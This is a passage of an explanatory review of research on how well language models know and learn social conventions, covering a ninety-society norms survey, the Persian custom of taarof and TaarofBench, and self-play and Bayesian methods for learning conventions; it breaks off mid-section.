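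| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread across societies, relative to survey** | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| **Correlation across societies** | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| **Correlation across scenarios within a society** | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| **Share of a society's respondents less accurate than the model** | 55% | 46% | 82% | 58% |

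In all four models' answers, the differences between societies were less than half as large as in the survey. Some of the survey's variation is chance, because a typical average comes from only 54 people. Correcting for this only slightly raises the models' spread, to between 47 and 54 percent of the survey's, and the correlations, to between .26 and .40.

These results are consistent with the American ones because the correlations within societies are high. People nearly everywhere find shouting at a funeral worse than talking in a park, and the survey's ratings vary far more between situations than between societies. A model that gave the same list of ratings for all 90 societies would therefore appear to have learned each one's conventions. The models' advantage over individual people is also smaller outside the American study. Averaged over the 90 societies, they were more accurate than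 46 to 82 percent of respondents, depending on the model. In the society where each model did worst, it was more accurate than only 2 to 17 percent.

Eriksson and colleagues cannot tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts fail to bring it out. Within a society, the models' ratings varied more than the respondents' did, so a general tendency to avoid extreme numbers is not the cause. The results changed little when the researchers used a 0–100 scale or asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was. Most respondents were students, so the researchers also asked GPT-5 about university students, but its answers correlated with the students' ratings at only .30.

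The survey's samples were not nationally representative, although their answers on belief in God and on two sets of values matched those from representative surveys fairly well. About four in ten participants failed an attention check, and the failure rate differed greatly between societies. Careless answers pull a society's averages towards the middle of the scale, so some of the apparent differences in norms may reflect how carefully people answered. The survey's main findings held when the researchers left out those who failed the check, but the comparison with the models used everyone's answers.

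Newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, which Eriksson and colleagues did not test, may do better. Among the four models they did test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before answering and had the two highest correlations across societies. GPT-5.4, which did not reason first, was no better than the older GPT-5. With so few models, the link between reasoning and higher correlations could be chance, but models may have learned more about other societies than their quick answers reflect.

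*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) found similar flattening in the questions people ask online. It compared questions posted on Yahoo! Answers by people in 18 countries with questions that models wrote when told to answer as someone from each country. On measures of style such as ambiguity and open-endedness, the human questions varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.0785 compared with 0.029 for the models' questions. The models came closest to people in Western countries. Fine-tuning a small model on questions from particular countries narrowed the gap by up to half, so the flattening can be at least partly corrected.

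### What the models knew better

In the ninety-society study, mostly the same behaviours were easy for all four models to predict. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but only .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. Part of the gap may arise because societies differ more about kissing, which would leave more variation to predict. Eriksson and colleagues allowed for that and found that the type of objection also mattered. The survey had asked what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem, and the models did better when more people chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense".

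One possible explanation is that people discuss cultural differences about vulgarity more openly, though the researchers call this provisional because they studied only 15 behaviours. Travel guides warn couples about kissing in public but rarely mention how people feel about conversation on a bus. If this is right, the gaps exist because people don't write some conventions down, and more text of the same kind would not fill them.

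Prompts in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, they raised the correlations across societies by .04 to .12 and closed between 22 and 69 percent of the gap between the models' spread and the survey's. But the prompt's language can also change how a model uses the scale, regardless of the society it is asked about. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. In two of the four models, using each society's own language increased the variation between societies but did not make it match the real differences any better.

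Algeria and Saudi Arabia make an especially clean comparison because respondents in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. A model can't use the language to tell the two societies apart, so it has to draw on what it has learned about how they differ. None of the models could do this, in English or in Arabic. Their scores ranged from −.19 to .10 on a measure where 1 means full recovery of the surveyed difference and 0 means none.

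When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, the closest match was Australia, with the United States second. But the default ratings were not especially close to those of actual Americans. In a ranking of the 90 societies by how closely their surveyed norms matched a model's default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th. Someone who asks a question without mentioning a country is therefore likely to get an answer that fits the model's estimate of American norms.

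The models also made smaller errors for countries with a high score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Eriksson and colleagues warn against concluding that models know these countries better because they have read more about them. People in more developed societies tended to have less unusual norms and to draw sharper contrasts between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Once the analysis allowed for both, most of the advantage disappeared, and for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 no reliable advantage remained. The sharper contrasts probably matter because the models exaggerate contrasts, so their errors are smaller where people also draw sharp ones. But development and sharp contrasts are so closely correlated that the analysis cannot rule out better knowledge as well.

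Text also mixes old conventions with current ones. Between 2000 and 2003, researchers had asked people in 26 of the societies about many of the same scenarios. Since then, crying and listening to music on headphones have become more acceptable almost everywhere, while flirting and arguing have become less acceptable. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models what people would have answered twenty years earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65 percent of scenarios, and the other three models for 46 to 52 percent. Guessing that every scenario had become more acceptable would have been right 56 percent of the time.

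### Do average ratings measure conventions?

All these tests compare models with averages of people's ratings, but a convention depends on what people expect of one another. The American participants read "please indicate how appropriate it would be" and then a situation. Participants in the global survey also rated appropriateness, after reading in an opening pledge that the researchers wanted accurate "measures of your opinions". Neither survey's appropriateness question was about what other people would do or think.

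Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova acknowledge that such ratings capture ideas about how people should behave, which they distinguish from regularities in behaviour, expectations of others and sanctions. The global survey included questions about how common each behaviour is, but it collected only about 377 of these ratings per scenario worldwide. That is roughly four per society, too few to show what people in a given society expect others to do.

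Strimling and colleagues reply that when people judge whether something is appropriate, they mostly report a shared standard as they see it, rather than their own taste. This is plausible for many everyday cases. Someone who hates overhearing conversations may still rate talking on a bus as appropriate because she knows it is allowed. But the ten diners who secretly dislike tipping could take the question to be about either the shared standard or their own taste. Some might rate leaving nothing as inappropriate because they expect the other diners to disapprove, and some might rate it as appropriate because they wouldn't mind it themselves.

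The study in which 320 people estimated the American averages offers a rough check, because those estimates are themselves expectations about other people's opinions. Individual estimates were poor, and many were extreme, but pooling them made them far more accurate, so what Americans on average expect others to think is fairly close to what others do think. For ordinary behaviour in the United States, average ratings are therefore probably a reasonable substitute for one part of a norm, people's beliefs about what others approve of. They would mislead in a group like the diners, where everyone misjudges everyone else in the same direction. The check also covers only Americans, and such misjudgments may be more common where people cannot safely say what they think.

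An average can also hide disagreement. An average rating of zero might mean that nobody cares, or that half a country strongly approves and the other half strongly disapproves, and a visitor would need different advice in each case. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found enough disagreement among people judging scenarios from their own country to argue against giving each nation a single fixed label.

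The ratings also don't show what happens to someone who breaks a norm. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), including Cristina Bicchieri, tested whether models can predict how other people will react to a violation. The six models predicted more punishment than people did. This may be because people write more often about violations that caused trouble than about those that everyone let pass.

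## What does a model have to know to act as a guest or a host?

A visitor might learn from a table of average ratings that refusing food is rude in one country and normal in another, but she won't learn what to say when her host offers her food for the third time and asks whether she is only being polite. Her reply should depend on who is the host, what the two have already said and what each expects the other to do next.

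### Two roles that fit together

The anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers's essay *The law of hospitality* (2012, first published in 1977) describes host and guest as unequal roles that define each other, with the guest complying with what the host decides. Hosts must protect their guests, attend to their needs and offer the best they have. Guests must accept what the host offers, and must not make demands, give orders to the household or take what nobody has offered. If a visitor helps herself to a slice of cake in the kitchen, she takes over the host's right to give it, even if he would have given her the same slice five minutes later.

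Repaying hospitality can change the relationship, as Pitt-Rivers found when he lived in a small town in Andalusia, Spain. The working people soon let him buy drinks in return for theirs, but the upper-class men never did. They joked that they would all come to London one day and ruin him, or promised that he could pay next time. Letting him pay would have brought him closer to being one of them. He concluded that they were keeping him a guest because a guest has no rights in the town and so cannot criticise or interfere.

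The roles also end at a boundary. According to Pitt-Rivers, a desert Arab host had to protect even an enemy under his roof but owed him nothing outside it, so guests used to slip away at night. Among the Kalinga of the Philippines, a host is responsible for a local guest only on his own property, but for a foreign guest throughout the region.

Pitt-Rivers thinks the paired roles of guest and host arise everywhere from the need to deal with strangers. Local custom then decides whether a good guest accepts, refuses, or refuses first and accepts later. Either answer can honour the host, since accepting shows that the offer is welcome and refusing implies that it is more than generous. A Spanish farmworker who offers his lunch to everyone in a railway carriage does not expect them to eat it, but refusing his food at his home is less acceptable. In Peru, according to a NormAd entry that *ExCAM*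 (2026) reproduces, a visitor can decline a drink or a snack but may offend by refusing a substantial meal. Pitt-Rivers bases his universal claim on a handful of societies and the *Odyssey*, so it is more a proposal than a finding. If he is right, a model could apply the same basic roles in every country but would have to learn how local custom expects a guest to answer an offer.

### How taarof works

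The linguist Sofia Koutlaki recorded dinners, visits and shopping trips among Iranians in Tehran and London for *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts* (2002). In her account, an offer of food typically goes through four steps.

1. *Offer.* A couple are about to go home when their hostess urges them to have some fruit.
2. *Ritual refusal.* The husband thanks her and says no. Guests almost always refuse a first offer, whether or not they want the food.
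3. *Renewed offer.* The hostess asks whether he is "doing taarof" and offers again. Iranians say that a host who offers only once has done a "dry and empty" taarof.
4. *Real answer.* A guest who wants the food now accepts with a show of reluctance. One who doesn't must make the refusal convincing. The husband mentions his sore throat, and the hostess replies that apples and bananas won't hurt it.

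The number of times a guest refuses before accepting varies. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a guest who refuses twice and accepts the third offer, while Koutlaki reports at least one refusal and often more. Even Iranians sometimes misjudge the number. One of Koutlaki's informants complained of hosts who become tiresome by pressing food on people, and another said that some guests leave the table half hungry because nobody insisted enough.

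Even an explicit assurance may be part of the ritual. Koutlaki recorded a shopkeeper in the Tehran bazaar who refused payment eight times, once swearing by God that he meant it "without taarof". The customers thanked him, which in that setting meant "no, we'll pay", and he took the money. Nobody was deceived, because they all knew he sold things for a living. Koutlaki explains that he insisted more than he would have with strangers because one customer was an acquaintance who had brought him a friend's business.

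Suppose another shopkeeper tells twenty customers that their goods cost nothing, but means it only for his nephew. A customer who knows only the words has a 1 in 20 chance of being the one the shopkeeper means. If the shopkeeper repeats the offer to his nephew and nine regulars, a customer who hears it twice still has only a 1 in 10 chance. The nephew can take the goods with confidence because he knows he is the nephew.

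English speakers get more help from the wording. Clear invitations usually give a time and place, often end by asking for a reply, and are probably genuine, according to CARLA's *Invitations*, a teaching page from the University of Minnesota. Babai Shishavan (2016), in *Refusals of invitations and offers in Persian*, found that the marks Isaacs and Clark identified occur in ritual refusals but do not always distinguish them from genuine ones. A model therefore also needs to know the speakers' relationship, the setting and how far the exchange has gone.

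### Testing models on taarof

The taxi scene comes from TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios by Gohari Sadr and colleagues. They wrote a third of the scenarios, using rules from academic and cultural sources, and had GPT-4 produce two variations of each. Native speakers reviewed all the scenarios. Each one gives the place, the two roles, some background and one remark, and the model has to reply to the remark.

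About 70 percent of the scenarios call for taarof. In one, a boss who gets up to pour coffee offers a cup to an employee, who should decline at first. In another, an employee has brought a traditional drink to a meeting and offers some to the CEO, who should accept because declining could seem disrespectful. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation written for that scenario, and its verdicts agreed with human ones in 94 percent of a sample of 50.

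The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups. One group was heritage speakers, who know Persian mainly through their families.

| | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| **Native Persian speakers** | 81.8% | 90.9% |
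| **Heritage speakers** | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| **Non-Iranians** | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| **Five models** | 34–42% | 76–93% |

When taarof was expected, the models did no better than people from outside Iran. Their high scores in the last column don't show that they know when Iranians drop taarof, because a model that accepted every offer would also do well there. The models did best on gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also includes refusing a gift at first, which would make the custom more common in their training text. They did worst on compliments and requests.

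Polite Guard, a program that classifies text by how polite it sounds, rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent met Persian expectations. When a co-worker offered to share lunch, for example, a model replied, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." The wording is gracious, but the speaker should first have refused, and a classifier that looks only at tone cannot detect that error. There were also misunderstandings in the other direction. One non-Iranian participant, playing a guest whose host kept insisting after a refusal, replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

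Some models gave the expected reply for the wrong reason. In one reply, GPT-4o insisted on paying for a woman's dinner on the grounds that men customarily pay, but taarof calls for insisting no matter who the other person is. GPT-4o met expectations in 43.6 percent of scenarios when the other speaker was a woman and 30.9 percent when the other speaker was a man, so gender stereotypes may account for some of its correct answers.

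### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on those where taarof is expected rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. The translation did not explain the rules, so the models must already have learned something about taarof that they did not use when prompted in English, even though those prompts gave Iran as the setting. Deleting the mention of Iran made little difference to the three larger models.

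But the models may have been repeating stock replies in Persian without understanding what they had missed in English. Persian offers come with such replies, and a model that has read many of these exchanges can continue them without recognizing that the offer is a ritual. This could also explain why prompts in the local language helped only a little in the ninety-society survey, where the answer was a number and a stock phrase was no use.

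*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) looked for knowledge that three open models have but don't use, with 9,261 scenarios about customs in 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which the host should set aside to open later. When told only the country, the models picked the documented behaviour from two options 76 to 87 percent of the time, but recommended it in free answers only 58 to 75 percent of the time. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models follow customs in open conversation.

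That gap is weak evidence that the models have knowledge they don't use, because a model choosing between two options can guess right half the time. A model that knew the custom in half the scenarios and guessed in the rest would pick correctly 75 percent of the time. After correcting for guessing, the three models score about 51, 67 and 75 percent, close to their scores of 58, 63 and 75 percent in free answers.

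A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers added a false rule to the prompt, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately, and the share of free answers that fitted the real custom fell to between 16 and 43 percent. They then blocked two of the models from using the false rule's words while answering. For Llama 3.1, this raised the share from 18 to 58 percent, almost the same as without the false rule. That recovery is unsurprising, because blocking the words throughout the network is much like deleting them. But blocking them in only four of the network's 32 layers (successive stages of processing) achieved 73 percent of the effect. The model still had the knowledge, but the false rule had overridden it. A user who is wrong about local etiquette can therefore lead a model to give bad advice about a custom it has learned.

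A model that knows a custom should also recognise when someone breaks it. Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested seven small models on pairs of scenes about 81 Iranian customs, including taarof. In each pair, one scene shows someone following the custom and the other shows someone breaking it. Six of the models were much better at accepting the correct behaviour than at rejecting the violation. Some agreed both that young people should stand when an elder enters and that they may stay seated for comfort.

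Further training on Persian text did not fix this. Llama 3.1 accepted 63 percent of the correct scenes and rejected 73 percent of the violations, an average of 68 percent. Dorna2, a version of Llama 3.1 with that further training, accepted 91 percent of the correct scenes but rejected only 30 percent of the violations, an average of about 60 percent. It accepted more scenes of both kinds but was no better at distinguishing them. Sakhaeirad and colleagues report that the seven models scored 21 percentage points lower on social scenarios than on factual questions, and infer that models can't apply facts they have learned. But the factual questions covered other matters, such as which fruit belongs on the table on Yalda night, a winter festival, so the scenarios may have been harder for other reasons.

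### What fine-tuning changed

Gohari Sadr and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on one part of TaarofBench, once with examples (supervised fine-tuning) and once with Direct Preference Optimization. They tested both versions on the other 105 scenarios. Variations of the same scene all went into the same part, so the test scenes were new to the models.

| Llama 3 | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place | All test scenarios |
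|---|---|---|---|
| **Before fine-tuning** | 37.2% | 63.0% | 43.8% |
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | 59.0% | 77.8% | 63.8% |
| **Direct Preference Optimization** | 79.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the improvements as 21.8 and 42.3 percent, but these are percentage points and apply only to the scenarios where taarof is expected. Relative to the starting accuracy in those scenarios, the gains are 59 and 114 percent. Adding twelve worked examples to the prompt, without any fine-tuning, raised accuracy in the same scenarios to 57.6 percent, nearly as much as supervised fine-tuning did.

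The supervised model got 93.5 percent of the taarof scenarios right in scenes it had trained on but only 59.0 percent in new ones, so much of what it learned did not carry over. The model trained with Direct Preference Optimization did better on new scenes. It did not do this by refusing everything, because its accuracy also rose where taarof was out of place, though only from 17 to 19 correct answers out of 27.

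The score of 79.5 percent is close to the native speakers' 81.8, but a reply scored as correct can still misuse the concept of a guest. In one test that the fine-tuned model passed, two friends were buying popcorn at a cinema and one offered to pay. The model politely insisted on paying instead, as taarof requires, but explained, "You're a guest in our home". It had learned to insist, but it got the setting wrong, and therefore also who, if anyone, was the host.

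Nearly one in five of the native speakers' answers did not meet the written expectations, which suggests that those expectations are not a perfect standard either. In one scenario, a boss proposes a sushi dinner to an employee who is allergic to seafood. The expected reply avoids mentioning the allergy at first. The fine-tuned model failed because it said it would choose a restaurant without seafood, a reply that many Iranians might well consider sensible.

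The test also stops after one reply, so a model that would refuse the boss's coffee however many times it was offered would still get full marks. TaarofBench therefore cannot show whether a model knows when to accept, or whether as a host it can tell that a guest has really had enough.

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tested longer exchanges, with customs from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. A small model talks for up to four turns with a larger one, which plays a local person and grants a request only if the small model follows an unstated custom. The small models generally followed the customs better when they could consult notes from earlier meetings.

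Neither this study nor the other two from 2026 tested the leading commercial models, and the models tested in TaarofBench date from 2024, so today's best models may well be better guests. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) points out that TaarofBench covers only one kind of interaction in one culture. A model that mastered it could still offend a host in Peru by refusing dinner.

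## Can a model learn a convention by practising, watching people or being corrected?

A visitor who has read nothing about taarof can still learn it in Iran by watching other guests and noticing when a host looks annoyed. Developers can give a program similar experience. They can also let it practise without people through *self-play*, against or alongside copies of itself. After each round, *reinforcement learning* makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely.

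### Practising without people

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play reaches, but in a coordination game it does. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, give the example of self-driving cars that practise in a virtual environment and may learn to avoid one another perfectly while driving on the wrong side of the road for the society they will enter.

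The same thing happened in their experiments. Ten simulated drivers moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another driver. Across 20 training runs, the drivers learned to keep left in some and right in others. They did well in their own group, but a driver from a left-hand group earned much less in a right-hand one. The rewards didn't favour either side, so more practice would not have helped.

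*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports a similar result for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances, in a version where the players cannot talk. DORA, a program that learned only from self-play, reached superhuman strength in a two-player version. In the full game, one copy of DORA did no better than average against programs that had learned from human games. When one of those programs played against copies of DORA, it lost by a wide margin.

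Some recent driving research seems to show the opposite. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a program on human driving in Boston, then let it practise in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. Without any examples of Singapore driving, it went from reaching its destination on 42 percent of trips to over 90 percent. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) used no human driving data. Their program practised only on maps with right-hand traffic, yet it kept left when they put it on Singapore's roads.

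In both studies, however, the map showed which way traffic runs, and TerraZero also penalises driving against the direction of a lane. The programs learned to follow lanes on a map that already recorded the local convention. Practice can be enough when the surroundings show the convention, but they may not show other conventions, such as whether a guest should refuse the first cup of tea.

### Adding a few observations

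Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed letting the program see a little of how the real group behaves while it practises. They call this *observationally augmented self-play*. The program learns a policy π, which gives the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*. Written as a quantity to maximise, its objective is

*J* = *R*(π, π′) + λ Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

- *R*(π, π′) is the reward the program can expect when its partners follow the policies π′, which they are learning at the same time. This term alone would be ordinary self-play.
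- Σ log π(*a* | *s*) measures how well the policy fits the observations. Each observation pairs a situation with what a member of the real group did in it. If the policy gives that action a probability of 0.9, the observation adds about −0.1. If the policy gives it 0.01, the observation adds about −4.6, so nearly ruling out something that people do is expensive.
- λ sets how much the observations count relative to the rewards. The researchers set it to 1.

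The method assumes that the real group is already in an equilibrium. A few observations of traffic are compatible with a huge number of policies, including absurd ones that keep left only at the junctions in the data. Very few of those policies are equilibria, and practice tends to find the ones that are, so the observations only have to distinguish keeping left from keeping right. If the group has no settled convention, this reasoning fails, and the program may learn a consistent pattern that nobody follows.

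In the traffic game, 20 observations (two for each driver) were enough for a newcomer to learn which side to drive on and earn nearly as much as a driver trained with the group. A program that only imitated the same 20 observations did badly.

The second experiment was about language. One program was given the goal, which was one of three landmarks, and sent one of 20 symbols to another program, which had to move to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and programs that had trained separately could not communicate. Imitation was enough for the speaker because it only had to learn three symbols. The listener also had to learn how to move, and imitation alone failed badly with fewer than about a thousand observations. When the listener also practised, it needed relatively few observations.

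In the third experiment, a stag hunt, two players on a grid earn 1 point for stepping on a plant. They earn 5 each for stepping on the stag at the same moment, but nothing for reaching it alone. Early in training, partners rarely reach the stag together, so chasing it seldom earns points, and self-play never led to joint hunting. The researchers created hunters by training them with rewards that made plants worth nothing. Newcomers who practised with the original rewards and saw a moderate number of the hunters' moves often learned to hunt too. They earned more than pairs who had trained together without observations, so the observations led to a better convention than practice alone did.

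Lerer and Peysakhovich also warn against forcing a policy to fit the data. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. The stable outcomes are all A and all B. Suppose the training procedure then forces one player to choose A because the data contain an A. It is now also stable for the other four to choose B, since each earns 3 and would earn only 1 by switching. The fifth earns nothing and would earn 4 by switching, but the procedure doesn't allow it. Among real people, the fifth player would switch. It is safer to use the data only to choose where learning starts, or to reduce λ gradually to zero. In their experiments, a constant λ seemed to do no harm.

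### From two examples to half an hour of driving

A French driver in England can see that everyone keeps left, but can't see everything the other drivers are reacting to. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, therefore added a second kind of data: actions without the situations that led to them. A second network learns to distinguish the newcomer's actions from the group's, and the newcomer learns to produce actions that this network classifies as the group's.

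This helps by ruling out policies. For example, four equally common situations and two possible actions allow 2⁴ = 16 policies, but if the group takes each action half the time, only 6 fit. In the experiments, the method improved on observationally augmented self-play with as few as two complete examples. But the sample of actions has to be representative. If it contained only one action, the second network would push the newcomer to take that action in every situation.

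Later researchers also combined practice with human data, but used the data differently. They trained an imitation model on human behaviour, then penalised the practising program whenever its choices strayed from that model's. The penalty applies in every situation the program meets, including those missing from the human data. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) applied this method to Diplomacy.

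Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data such a method needs for driving. Their program was rewarded for reaching its destination and penalised for colliding or leaving the road. After practising for the equivalent of about 60 years, it caused a collision in 2.1 percent of scenarios when tested among replays of real traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 0.7 percent, and 30 hours did no better. A leading imitation system with the same 30 minutes of data caused collisions in 12.5 percent of scenarios.

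The human data also led the program to leave more room, yield at intersections and take 64 time steps to finish a trip instead of 38. The original rewards didn't encourage any courtesy beyond avoiding collisions.

The recorded drivers follow their old paths whatever the program does, and in some tests they cut in so abruptly that the program could hardly have avoided them. The replays show that the program fits in with what people did on the day of the recording. But conventions depend on each side interpreting the other's actions, and the replays can't show whether a driver who sees the program slow down will correctly take this as an invitation to go first.

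### Assuming that everyone follows the same rules

All these methods need an enormous amount of practice, whereas a person who sees three guests take off their shoes usually takes off her own. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, attribute such quick learning to the newcomer's assumption that most people follow the same set of norms, even though she doesn't yet know what the norms are. She can then treat everybody's behaviour as evidence about those shared norms. Their behaviour is especially informative when they pass up something they want, such as ripe apples on someone else's land.

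Suppose a newcomer to a village knows that guests either refuse the first offer of tea or accept it. She considers the two conventions equally likely, and expects 90 percent of guests to follow whichever one the village has. She then sees three guests refuse. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each convention by the probability of what she saw:

- *If the convention is to refuse:* 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.3645
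- *If the convention is to accept:* 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.0005

The probability that the convention is to refuse is therefore 0.3645 / (0.3645 + 0.0005), or about 99.9 percent. If only two of the three had refused, the products would be 0.5 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.0405 and 0.5 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.0045, and the probability would be 90 percent. A single refusal on its own would give the same probability, because each acceptance cancels one refusal.

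Now suppose that each villager might have a separate rule, unrelated to anyone else's. After seeing three guests refuse, the newcomer would have learned only about those three people. She would still give the fourth guest a 50 percent chance of refusing, and she would have to observe every villager separately.

Assuming that norms are shared makes learning fast, but the assumption fails when a population is divided. Suppose 60 percent of the villagers come from families that refuse and 40 percent from families that accept. Of the first ten guests, six refuse and four accept. The four acceptances cancel four refusals, and the remaining two refusals make the odds 81 to 1 that the convention is to refuse, a probability of 98.8 percent. The newcomer now expects about 89 percent of guests to refuse, though only 60 percent do. After a hundred guests in the same proportions, she would be practically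 certain of the convention, but her prediction would be no better.

She could notice that something is wrong, because if the village had one convention with 90 percent compliance, four or more exceptions among ten guests would turn up only about 1.3 percent of the time. But her calculation compares only two possibilities, and in both, the whole village shares one convention. She would have to add a third, that families differ, and then learn which family each guest belongs to.

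Oldenburg and Tan tested their method in a simulated orchard beside a river that gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms. For example, cleaners had to clean the river when it was more than 30 percent dirty, and farmers had to pay them in apples. A newcomer watched them and considered 68 candidate norms. Nobody punished violations, so it had only the others' behaviour to learn from. The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 time steps, whereas earlier methods that learned from rewards and sanctions had needed millions.

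By the end, the newcomer had accepted 83 percent of the real norms, but only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real. Some of the extra ones overlapped with real norms, and others came from coincidences. Because the cleaners did their work, nobody ever moved about while the river was more than 55 percent dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving about was forbidden at such times. It also underestimated a real norm, the duty to pay the cleaner. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay, which was hard, so the newcomer gave the duty only a 40 percent probability, though most people would see that the farmers were trying to pay.

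Norms that apply to one role are also harder to learn, because fewer people demonstrate them. In another experiment, where newcomers replaced agents that died, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 time steps. But agents did not reliably pass on duties specific to one role, even when they lived for 600 time steps. A model learning how to be a guest has the same difficulty if most of the people it observes are hosts.

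### Learning from a refusal

Liu and colleagues used their simulated conversations with local people to test whether small models can learn customs from being refused. In one of the 1,264 scenarios across five countries, the learner has to get a freight and cold-storage contract from Stacey Wilson, a manager in New Zealand who chats and jokes but expects precise figures. If the learner takes her relaxed manner to mean that vague promises are enough, she refuses the contract. She is instructed not to explain why or correct the learner.

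Afterwards a judge gives the learner a reputation score of 1 if it followed every custom on a hidden checklist, 0 if it followed some of them and −1 if it violated any. The researchers compared four ways of handling this experience. The default model simply talks. A second version writes a sentence of reasoning about the situation before each reply. A third updates notes on the other person's beliefs and desires at every turn. The fourth, with *reflective memory*, waits until the conversation is over, rereads it together with the score, and writes down general norms for next time. Each learner met 50 scenarios per country three times. For the two kinds of memory, these are the averages over the second and third meetings:

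| Learner | Default | Reasoning first | Notes at every turn | Reflective memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4 E4B** | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| **Gemma 4 E2B** | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Qwen3 4B** | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

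Reflective memory helped all six models, though even the best result was far below 1. Taking notes at every turn made both Llama models worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that frequent updates amplify noise, which is plausible because a single cool reply from a host could mean many things. Most of the improvement came by the second meeting, and a third meeting did not consistently add more.

A model could do better on a repeated scenario just by remembering what went wrong there, so the researchers also gave two of the models their notes and tested them on new scenarios. Compared with the default, the notes raised the score by 0.12 for Gemma 4 E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3 8B, less than the gains of 0.21 and 0.18 in repeated scenarios. The smaller gains still show that some of the notes apply more widely.

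The notes might also have worked by helping the models recall customs from their training text. To check this, the researchers reversed some real customs, for example by requiring special respect for children instead of elders. With reflective memory, Gemma 4 E4B's score rose from −0.42 to −0.03, so it evidently learned something it could not have recalled from its training text. However, only 15 scenarios used reversed customs, and the model still broke them about as often as it followed them.

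One larger model, Gemma 4 31B, plays the local person and also acts as the judge, though as judge it has no memory of playing the role. The customs come from collections that people compiled, but the model decides what counts as following them, both in the conversation and in the score. If it misunderstands a Japanese custom, the learner gets the same wrong lesson from both, and a higher score means only that the learner has adapted to the misunderstanding. Human checkers accepted 55 of 60 sampled judgments, so this probably doesn't happen often. The judge might also favour learners from its own Gemma family, but that would not explain why memory helped the Qwen and Llama models too.

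The simulated locals are also more consistent than real ones. Their instructions require them to refuse if the learner misses any item on the checklist, however charming the learner is. Real hosts forgive guests, misread them and disagree with each other, as Koutlaki's informants did about how often a host should insist. A learner that does well with Stacey Wilson has learned to satisfy a fixed list of expectations, but it hasn't had to deal with a person whose expectations change in response to its behaviour.

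### Rules that a model cannot have read about

Two other studies from late 2026 used only invented norms, and their results are less encouraging. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a small model joins two others in answering difficult exam questions. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they reply "No response."

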